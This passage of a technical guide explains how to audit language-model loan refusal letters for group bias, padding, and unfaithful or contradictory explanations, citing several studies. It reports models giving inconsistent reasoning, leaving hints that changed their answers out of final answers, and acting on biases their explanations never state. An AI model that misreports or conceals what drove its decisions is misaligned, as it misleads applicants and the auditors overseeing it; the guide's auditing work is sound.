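$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{name}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{name}}$ is the standard deviation due to the choice of name within a group, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. More runs reduce only the second term. With a thousand letters to Anna, we could estimate very precisely how the model writes to Anna, but we would learn little about how it writes to women in general.

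Letters to different applicants may vary greatly in length because some cases are more complicated than others. Pairing also removes this variation, since both letters in a pair are about the same case. The auditor should send the two prompts close together and in random order. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake the effect of a mid-audit model update for a difference between letters to men and women.

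### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The model gives each possible next word a score $z_i$, and the probability of choosing word $i$ is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ falls, the word with the highest score becomes more likely. At zero, the software always picks that word, so the same prompt should always produce the same letter.

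In practice it often does not, because computers round numbers as they add them. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A service that processes requests from many users together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. When two words have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the letter may then differ.

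Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations. But even a model that always gave the same letter for the same prompt would give Thomas and Martin different letters. Repeating those prompts would produce the same difference each time, which could easily look like a reliable finding. Only testing other names and cases would show that the difference was arbitrary.

The audit should also run the model at the temperature the bank uses to write its letters, which may be above zero. Some services do not let users change the temperature.

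### Calculating the noise floor

Suppose equivalent prompts produce letters whose lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 words. Two such letters, with lengths $X_1$ and $X_2$, differ by $D = X_1 - X_2$. There is no bias, so $D$ has a mean of zero. The variances of the two lengths add, so $D$ has a variance of $2\sigma^2 = 800$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about 28.3 words.

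Now suppose the auditor ignores which letter was longer and records only the size of the gap, $|D|$. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The average gap is therefore:

$$E|D| = \sigma\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 22.6 \text{ words}$$

Two unbiased letters thus differ by more than 22 words on average, so an auditor who reported that "letters to men and women differed by an average of 22.6 words" would have found only random variation.

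A significance test makes this mistake look more convincing. Since the average of $D^2$ is $2\sigma^2$, the standard deviation of the absolute gap is:

$$SD(|D|) = \sqrt{2\sigma^2 - \frac{4\sigma^2}{\pi}} \approx 17.1 \text{ words}$$

The average gap divided by this standard deviation is about 1.32, whatever the value of $\sigma$. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. A standard t-test of whether an average differs from zero multiplies this ratio by the square root of the number of pairs. With 20 unbiased pairs, the result is typically about 5.9, far above the roughly 2.1 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Absolute differences cannot be negative, so testing them against zero will find "bias" in practically any model whose output varies. This mistake appears in published research on generated explanations.

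The same test is also poor at detecting real bias. If letters to women were 5 words shorter, the average absolute gap would rise only from 22.6 to 22.9 words.

The solution is to keep the sign of each difference by always subtracting in the same direction, for example Anna's word count minus Thomas's. Random differences are then positive about as often as negative and tend to cancel out, while a consistent difference between women and men remains.

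For comparison, the auditor randomly assigns one name in each placebo pair to Anna's role and the other to Thomas's, then treats the pair exactly like a real one. The average signed difference across the placebo pairs should be close to zero. If it clearly is not, the procedure is at fault. For example, the software might always have sent the prompt in Anna's role second, and the model might have changed in between. The spread of the placebo differences also shows how much noise to expect in the real pairs. A hundred placebo pairs are enough to estimate the standard deviation of these differences to within about 14 percent.

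Some measures have no sign, such as a score for how far apart two letters are in meaning. For these, the auditor should test whether the average distance is larger in real pairs than in placebo pairs, not whether it is larger than zero. The same approach works for absolute differences in length, and it can reveal a bias that cancels out in the signed average, such as when women get longer letters about car loans but shorter ones about business loans.

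### How many pairs to test

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference that the auditor wants to detect. Five words may sound trivial, but "A shorter loan would help" is only five words long. The usual convention is to accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and to want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The second figure is known as the test's power. For a true difference of $\delta$ words, the number of pairs is:

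$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With $\sigma = 20$ and $\delta = 5$, the formula gives about 251 pairs, or 502 letters. The average of 251 signed differences has a standard error of about 1.8 words, so the auditor would call a result significant if it was more than 3.5 words from zero. When the true difference is 5 words, the result will be significant about four times in five.

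Detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 words, takes four times as many pairs, about 1,005, while detecting a 10-word difference takes 63. These figures assume that the auditor tests the real pairs against zero and uses the placebo pairs to check the procedure. Subtracting the placebo average from the real one protects better against faults in the procedure, but it adds noise, so the auditor would need about 502 pairs of each kind to detect a 5-word difference.

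Pairing reduces the sample size an audit needs. Suppose letters to different applicants vary by a further 60 words because their cases differ. By the same formula, an auditor who compared unrelated men and women would need about 2,512 people in each group to detect the same 5-word difference.

For the same number of letters, new cases usually add more precision than repeated runs. Suppose a quarter of the variance within a case comes from the choice of name and three quarters from chance. Running each prompt four times would reduce the number of pairs needed from 251 to 110 but increase the number of letters from 502 to 880. Repetition makes sense when suitable cases are scarce. The cases should also resemble the bank's real ones, since 251 pairs based on the same few applicants would show little about how the model treats other applicants.

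Word counts are not perfectly normally distributed, because a few letters may be very long. This rarely matters much with hundreds of pairs, but the auditor can check by reversing the sign of each difference at random and recalculating the average, perhaps 10,000 times. If there is no bias, the signs are arbitrary, so the real average should not stand out from the recalculated ones. This method also works for other measures, such as the number of hedges or pieces of advice.

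A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the letters are equal. With only 30 pairs, an auditor would miss a true difference of 5 words about 84 percent of the time. A confidence interval is more informative. If 251 pairs gave an average difference of 1 word, the 95 percent interval would run from about −2.5 to 4.5 words, which would rule out a difference of 5 words in either direction. With 10,000 pairs, by contrast, an auditor could detect a difference of 0.8 words, which no reader would notice. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference matters.

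### Correcting for many tests

An audit usually involves more than one test. Measuring four faults across five group comparisons takes 20 tests. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. An auditor who reported only the significant result would make a fair model look biased.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests would then have to reach the 0.25 percent level, and detecting a 5-word difference would take about 478 pairs instead of 251. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It ranks the tests by p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no bias), compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first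 one above its threshold.

The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings. The auditor finds the largest rank $i$ at which the $i$-th smallest p-value is no more than $0.05 \times i/20$, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. The method suits an early search for problems that the auditor will test again with new letters. Before accusing a lender of writing worse letters to a particular group, an auditor should use Holm's method. With either method, the auditor has to count every test, including those with no significant result, and should list the tests before generating the letters.

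## Measuring unnecessary length

An explanation can be long because the case is complicated, so length is a fault only when some of the words add no reason, evidence or qualification. Such padding matters because a longer explanation can make readers more confident in it.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) distinguishes length from padding in its instructions for scoring verbosity from 0 to 4. A response can get a 3 or 4 only if the scorer can point to sentences that repeat earlier content. A long response gets a 2 if every part adds something new and useful.

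*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates padding from redundancy, which includes offering several overlapping solutions when one is enough. Nineteen engineers compared expert answers to 363 questions about chip-design code with answers from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They found redundancy in 65.7 percent of the models' answers and 4.4 percent of the experts', and padding in 69.1 percent of the models' answers and 5.8 percent of the experts'. They still found the model's answer more readable in 58.3 percent of cases, although labels told them which answer was which. Asking readers whether an explanation reads well is therefore a poor test for padding. Nearly half of the models' answers also left out part of what the expert's answer covered, so a text can be both too long and incomplete.

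### One refusal, four measures

Suppose a bank's language model writes this invented letter of 120 words:

> Thank you for your interest in taking out a loan with us. We understand that a loan application is an important step, and we considered yours carefully. Unfortunately, after careful consideration, we have refused it. One reason is the length of the loan. You asked for 48 months, which is a long term, and a long term raised our estimate of the risk that you would not repay. The other reason is your account balance. Your balance is low, and a low balance also raised our estimate of that risk. In short, the long term and the low balance both counted against you. A shorter term might improve your chances, but probably not enough unless your balance is also higher.

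The same information fits into 45 words:

> We refused your loan application because the 48-month term and your low account balance both raised our estimate of the risk that you would not repay. A shorter term might improve your chances, but probably not enough unless your balance is also higher.

| Measure | Long letter | Short letter |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 120 | 45 |
| Words beyond a minimal sufficient answer | 75 | 0 |
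| Distinct reasons per 100 words | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Words that only repeat earlier ones | 16 | 0 |

Word count is easy to calculate but does not distinguish padding from content. It works better with paired prompts, because both letters explain the same case and so have the same minimal answer. If that answer has $B$ words and the letters have $L_1$ and $L_2$ words, the difference in excess words is $(L_1 - B) - (L_2 - B) = L_1 - L_2$. The auditor can therefore compare groups without writing a minimal answer, but still has to check whether the extra words are useful.

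Counting the words in each letter beyond those needed for a minimal answer shows how padded the letters are overall. The result depends on who writes the minimal answer. For example, another auditor might keep the thanks.

Counting reasons per 100 words ignores the value of advice and qualifications. A model can also raise the count by splitting one reason in two or adding one that barely affected the decision, so the auditor should count only reasons that the SHAP table supports. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) measures density automatically, by multiplying the share of a text's words that match a reference text by a penalty for exceeding the reference's length. A good paraphrase would score lower on this measure because fewer of its words match the reference.

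Only 16 of the letter's 75 unnecessary words are repetition, and they are in "after careful consideration" and the sentence beginning "In short". Most of the rest are courtesies and roundabout phrasing. Software that looks for repeated wording would find even less repetition, because the "In short" sentence restates both reasons in different words. Only five of the letter's 118 three-word sequences repeat an earlier one.

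### YapBench

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) used minimal answers to build a test called YapBench. It has 304 prompts that need only a short reply: 60 unclear messages, such as "help" or a string of punctuation, 126 questions about simple facts, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt, they cut an answer down to the shortest version that was still correct, clear and sufficient. If they kept disagreeing about the minimum, they rewrote or removed the prompt.

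The YapScore is the number of characters beyond that minimum:

$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of the model's reply to prompt $i$ and $B_i$ is the length of the minimal answer. The YapIndex takes the median score for each of the three kinds of prompt and averages the three medians, so a few very long replies cannot dominate it. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them both with and without a reasoning mode. The newest models date from late 2025. The table shows six of the 76.

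| Model | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Simple facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (lowest) | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98 | 27 | 263 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 (highest) | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The model with the least padding was one of the oldest. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to write more, but the correlation was only 0.21 and could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same index, but one pads its replies to unclear messages and the other pads its answers to factual questions. An average over all of a bank's letters could similarly hide padding that affects only one kind of case.

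YapScore's main weakness is that it penalizes additions that are true and that some readers would need. In an example from Borisov and colleagues, a model asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius could answer "0". A reply that also mentions standard pressure and the effect of impurities gets a YapScore of 146. YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score. The benchmark also has no prompts that call for detail.

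Even a minimal refusal letter has to include every ground that would have been enough for refusal by itself. Two people should write this minimal letter independently and settle any differences before they see the model's letters.

### Measuring padding without a minimal answer

Writing a minimal letter for every case is slow. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, instead uses a language model to produce three shorter versions of each answer: a paraphrase, a selection of its most relevant sentences, and a copy with unnecessary words deleted. A model then checks that each version keeps the meaning and all the names and dates. The score appears to be the average share of the original words that the three versions keep. The paper's definitions suggest that it is the share removed, but that would give padded answers higher scores, which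 doesn't fit the paper's results. If all three versions of the 120-word letter had 45 words, the letter would score 0.375.

The scores correlated with conciseness ratings from three people at 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. When a language model simply rated conciseness from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.11. However, GPT-4o wrote the test's verbose answers by adding filler to normal ones, and such padding may be easier to detect than the kind models produce unprompted.

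### Verbosity compensation

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, suggested that models pad their answers when they are unsure. They called this verbosity compensation and compared it to human hesitation. They defined it as giving an answer that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They tested 14 models, all now old, on questions with reference answers of one to three words, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose.

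Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate of verbose answers, at 13.62 percent, and GPT-4o averaged 29.39 percent. The abstract's figure of 50.40 percent for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one dataset of questions about whole books and film scripts. The highest average the paper reports is 74.19 percent, for Mistral 7B, but the five rates listed for that model average 53.6 percent.

Some verbose replies used extra words instead of giving the answer. For example, one model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied "It is very large" instead of "3,029". Other verbose replies repeated the question, listed several possible answers, or added details or formatting.

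Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. Recall was 12.07 percentage points higher for concise answers than for verbose ones, averaged over all models and datasets. The gap was 8.57 points in the published version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-3.5 Turbo identified verbose answers by comparing them with the reference answers. Neither figure shows that padding causes errors, because a hard question could make an answer both longer and less accurate.

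The models were also less certain of their wording when they wrote longer answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest, based on a few examples, that when no informative word stands out, a model starts with a safe one, perhaps by repeating the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence.

### Whether length signals uncertainty in later models

If later models behaved the same way, a long explanation could be a sign that the answer is wrong. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They had 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answer 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, once unaided and once with a report of relevant evidence. Without the report, the median length was 280 tokens for correct responses and 256 for wrong ones. With it,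 the medians were 660 for correct responses and 668 for wrong ones.

They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random correct response is longer than a random wrong one, minus the probability that it is shorter. Delta was 0.04 without the report and −0.004 with it. Ignoring ties, the wrong response was longer in about 48 and 50 percent of pairs, respectively, so length was almost useless for identifying wrong responses. But the comparison pooled all 34 models, and differences in how much each usually writes could hide a relationship between length and correctness within individual models.

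Length was far more informative in competition mathematics. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of 0.838 to 0.929 in eight models, where 0.5 is chance. The radiology results would score about 0.5. The paper argues that length is a strong signal only when it varies widely with difficulty, as it does in open-ended mathematics but not in multiple-choice tests. For the same eight models, the score was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on other kinds of questions.

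The relationship between length and accuracy also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3 percent in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4 percent in the longest. QwQ-32B's accuracy declined gradually, by only about 27 points, and its longest answers were not its least accurate. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four tests, the median wrong answer had 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning as the median correct one, but the lengths of wrong and correct answers overlapped too much to judge a single answer by its length.

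These mathematics results mostly concern the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which an applicant wouldn't see. They apply even less to explanation narratives, because the language model that writes the letter did not make the credit decision. So a long refusal letter is not evidence that the decision was doubtful.

### Explingo

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, studied padding in explanation narratives directly. Their system has a narrator, which turns SHAP values into prose, and a grader, which scores the result. Both used GPT-4o, but a formula based on word count gave the grade for conciseness:

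$$\text{grade} = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } L \le F L_{\max} \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{L}{F L_{\max}}\right) & \text{if } F L_{\max} < L < 2 F L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } L \ge 2 F L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

$L$ is the narrative's word count, $F$ is the number of features it has to explain, and $L_{\max}$ is the most words it should ideally use per feature. A narrative that covers more features can therefore be longer without scoring lower.

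Zytek and colleagues tested the system on predictions about house prices, students, mushrooms and malware. They compared a plain prompt with prompts that included sample narratives. Some samples were handwritten, and others were model outputs that the grader had already scored well. Every grade in the table is out of 4.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0.850 |
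| One handwritten example | 3.289 | 3.511 | 3.749 |
| One handwritten and three generated examples | 3.800 | 3.800 | 3.734 |

With the plain prompt, the narratives were accurate but far too long. A grade of 0.850 corresponds to a narrative about 1.8 times the ideal maximum. One short example almost eliminated the excess length, but accuracy and completeness fell.

The drop in accuracy may be partly a grading error. The grader gave zero for accuracy to every narrative scored in one malware dataset, possibly because the narratives used words such as "larger" and the grader had no information about typical sizes. It is also unclear whether the generated examples restored accuracy. The paper's per-dataset results, which combine its two best settings, average only 3.21. An auditor who tries this method should check the shorter letters against the SHAP table again.

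### What a length cap can delete

Suppose the bank limits its letters to 35 words. The model could comply by ending the 45-word letter early, at "A shorter term might improve your chances." That version still gives both reasons but omits the warning that a shorter term probably won't be enough. The applicant might reapply for a 24-month loan with the same account balance and be refused again.

None of the measures would reveal the problem. The number of reasons per 100 words would rise from 4.4 to 5.7, and there would still be no repetition or excess. With a maximum of 20 words per feature, the Explingo grade would rise from 3.5 to a perfect 4. Any disclaimer the bank required would leave even less room for reasons and qualifications. Ghafari and colleagues warn that essential regulatory disclosures can look redundant, so software that removes padding could delete them too.

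One remedy is to let the excess-length score go below zero. The 35-word letter would then score −10, which shows it is shorter than the minimal sufficient answer. But a letter can also leave out the warning and fill the space with courtesies, so the auditor should list the reasons, advice and qualifications each letter needs and fail any letter that omits one, whatever its length.

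## Checking whether explanations contradict the answer or each other

A letter can contain every reason the applicant needs and still contradict itself or the decision. Suppose the bank now uses a language model to make its loan decisions as well as to explain them. These self-explanations are harder to check because there is no SHAP table to compare them with. The auditor can look for incompatible reasons in the same case, explanations that lower the model's confidence in its answer, and details that change the decision but never appear among the reasons.

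### Repeating the question

The simplest test is to submit one application several times, sometimes reworded, and compare the reasons. Two explanations contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. If one letter mentions the length of the loan and another mentions the low account balance, both may be right, since each may give one of two real causes. The letters conflict if one cites the credit history in the applicant's favour and another cites it against the applicant. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating single runs as definitive evidence, so the auditor should report how often conflicts occur over many runs.

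This kind of test goes back to *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019). The researchers tested a model that read two sentences, decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. They turned each explanation into its opposite, for example by deleting "not", and trained another model to generate a new input sentence that would lead the first model to give that opposite explanation. Starting from 9,824 test cases, they found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In one pair, the model gave "Snowboarding is done outside" as a reason for one answer and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another.

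The researchers checked 100 of the pairs by hand and found that 82 percent used realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51 percent of the cases. They tried three times to find contradictions by reading through explanations and found none. An auditor who reads a small sample of letters could easily miss contradictions too.

Two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers one question about a picture "because there is a dog in the image" and another "because there is no dog in the image". If the model detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, both explanations are faithful, and the fault lies in how the model decides.

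Explanations can agree with each other and still be false. A model could cite the length of the loan every time, even if the applicant's postcode decided the case. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves were highly stable, with reliability scores of 0.8 to 0.95, but fit other models about as well as the models that gave them. Those descriptions concerned general behaviour rather than single decisions, but they show that a model's account of itself can be consistent without being very informative about that model.

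### Reversing the question

Some contradictions appear only when the auditor also asks the question in reverse. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" In each pair, the correct answer is Yes to one question and No to the other. Each model answered every question 10 times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

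In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered No. For the reversed question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered No again. Each argument sounds acceptable on its own, but the two are inconsistent. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

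Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, the model had to lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points across similar questions, and the correct answer to the less accurately answered question had to go against that leaning. By this standard, 13.49 percent of GPT-4o-mini's pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

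Ambiguous questions can produce false contradictions. Earlier versions of the study had contradiction rates of 3.2 to 19.6 percent, which fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed more ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates may not reflect any real contradiction.

The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. A different word order might make a model recall different facts and so reach a different conclusion, without having chosen an answer beforehand. In the typical model, 52 percent of unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts stated, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18 percent, the model changed its argument but kept the same facts, which different recall cannot explain.

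An auditor could ask the bank's model whether Maria is a safer borrower than Peter, then whether Peter is safer than Maria. The two applicants should differ clearly in risk, because if they are equally safe, "no" is the right answer to both questions.

### Whether the explanation supports the answer

An explanation can also fail by supporting the wrong answer. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why it was fake. Both explanations cited the review's positive language. A reason that fits both answers equally well does not explain why the model chose one over the other.

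Zhao and Daumé measure this with a score called PEX, for prediction-explanation consistency. Its original form compares how likely the model would be to write the explanation $e$ after giving its actual answer $a$ and after giving the opposite answer, $\neg a$:

$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(e \mid Q(q,a))}{M(e \mid Q(q,\neg a))}$$

Here $M$ stands for the model's probabilities, $q$ is the question, and $Q$ is a prompt that states the question and an answer and asks for the reasons. The probability of a whole text is hard to estimate and depends on its length. Zhao and Daumé therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the comparison round, and their experiments use this adjusted form:

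$$C'(e) = \log \frac{M(a \mid Q'(q,e))}{M(\neg a \mid Q'(q,e))} - \log \frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

The prompt $Q'$ contains the question and the explanation but not the answer. The score is how much adding the explanation to the prompt changes the log-odds the model assigns to the answer.

Suppose the bank's model gives refusal a probability of 0.8. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the log-odds (their natural logarithm) are 1.39. Adding the model's own explanation to the prompt lowers the probability to 0.7 and the log-odds to 0.85. The PEX score is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54. The negative score means that the explanation counts as evidence against refusal, even though the model would still refuse the loan.

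Zhao and Daumé call explanations with negative scores inconsistent and count only those above 2 as consistent. A score of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would raise the probability of refusal from 0.8 to 0.97. They tested three open models on genuine and fake reviews of hotels and Amazon products, then trained the models to prefer their own highest-scoring explanations. The table shows average scores before and after training.

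| Model | Explanations scoring below 0 | Hotel reviews, before and after | Product reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | −5.6, −0.5 | −6.5, −3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 75.4% | −3.9, 2.7 | −4.4, −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.7% | 1.3, 5.1 | −1.7, 0.1 |

The paper reports these gains as 43.1 to 292.3 percent, but percentages mean little on a scale that crosses zero. Three of the six averages were still negative after training, and only two exceeded 2.

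The training did make the explanations more informative. Zhao and Daumé showed new models 10 or 20 of a trained model's answers with explanations, then tested how well the new models imitated its answers to other reviews. Explanations written after the consistency training raised the imitators' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 1.5 to 9.7 points more than explanations written before it.

The high rates of inconsistency may partly reflect the method. Zhao and Daumé had first trained the models to classify reviews, because they otherwise did little better than chance. The prompt with an explanation has a different format from the prompt without one, and an unfamiliar format could make a model less confident whatever the explanation contains. Even the best of Mistral's sampled explanations for each hotel review scored −2.1 on average, which is consistent with such an effect. Rewording the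 prompt also changed the ranking of explanations, with rank correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 between versions. An auditor can measure the effect of the format by replacing the explanation with a neutral text of similar length and subtracting the resulting score from the explanation's score.

An explanation can have a high PEX score and still be false, because PEX measures how strongly a text persuades the model, and a persuasive text may not describe what produced the decision. For example, if a letter wrongly blames a refusal on a "critical" credit history, the model could become surer of the refusal after reading it, even though the history had originally counted in the applicant's favour.

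PEX also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on questions with two possible answers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a method that needs only the model's answers. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support the other answer, then answers the question again in a new session with the edited text. If the answer changes, the method counts the original explanation as faithful. But the answer may change only because the model follows whatever text it is given.

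### Testing a stated reason

Some explanations include a claim that the auditor can test directly. If the explanation for refusing a loan is that the application contains no proof of income, the auditor can add the proof and resubmit the application.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested six small open models. Each model answered a question by choosing among candidates with short profiles, then named a candidate it had rejected and a fact it said was missing from that candidate's profile. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile did contain the fact. An auditor can find such errors without running an experiment, by comparing each complaint with the profile.

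Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. When three of the models chose among four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not significant for the other three models, or for the first three when they chose among six candidates.

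The strongest result did not depend on the reason the model gave. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when added to the profile it had criticised than when added to one it had not mentioned. So if a refusal turns into an approval after the auditor adds proof of income, the auditor still needs to know how often adding an irrelevant document has the same effect.

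Rastogi also found a serious error in the software that read the models' answers. In 17.1 percent of the responses suitable for checking, one of the software's rules picked the candidate the model had just rejected. Without the correction, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### Causes the explanation leaves out

An explanation may pass all these tests and still omit what determined the model's decision. To find omissions, the auditor changes one detail, sees whether the decision changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions that detail.

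According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, this approach began in 2023 with Turpin and colleagues' experiments on cues that models' explanations didn't mention, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a correct answer always in the same position. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues applied a similar test in 2025 to two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

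Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. How often a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the type of hint, and was 53.9 percent across the models when the hint was an answer suggested by the user.

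These rates depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a suggestion from a user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. An auditor should therefore define in advance what counts as acknowledging a hint and have people check a sample of the classifications.

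Which part of the output the auditor examines matters even more. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though a short answer will leave out much of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

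Explanations can also stress details that had little effect and omit ones that changed the decision, so mentioning a detail does not show that it mattered. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but only 20 to 68 percent of the explanations mentioned the framing. When the researchers raised a stated probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92 to 97 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. The paper cautions that a changed number is easier to mention than a change in wording.

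### Searching for unstated biases

An auditor who tests only sex, race and age will miss biases that nobody thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such biases. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. The applications are then rewritten as paired prompts to test each detail.

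The analysis uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, 60 applicants get a loan only with a formally written application and 30 only with an informal one. Without bias, the changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10$$

This is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level, and it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 candidate details. The bias is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. Under this method, the bias counts as unstated if no more than 30 percent of the responses in the 90 changed pairs cite writing style as a reason.

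Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses where the decision had changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the application, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it.

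The unstated sex and race biases found all favoured women or minority groups. Other biases would put someone like Maria at a disadvantage. Two Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved applicants 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more often when they seemed proficient in English, and the Gemma models also preferred formal writing.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow biases they had chosen. The method detected 85 percent of the biases the model was told to hide, and correctly set aside all those it was told to state openly. The method can find only biases that the first language model suggests. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended detail, which was the main reason a quality check rejected 42 percent of the suggested details. An unstated influence may be legitimate, so somebody has to judge each result.

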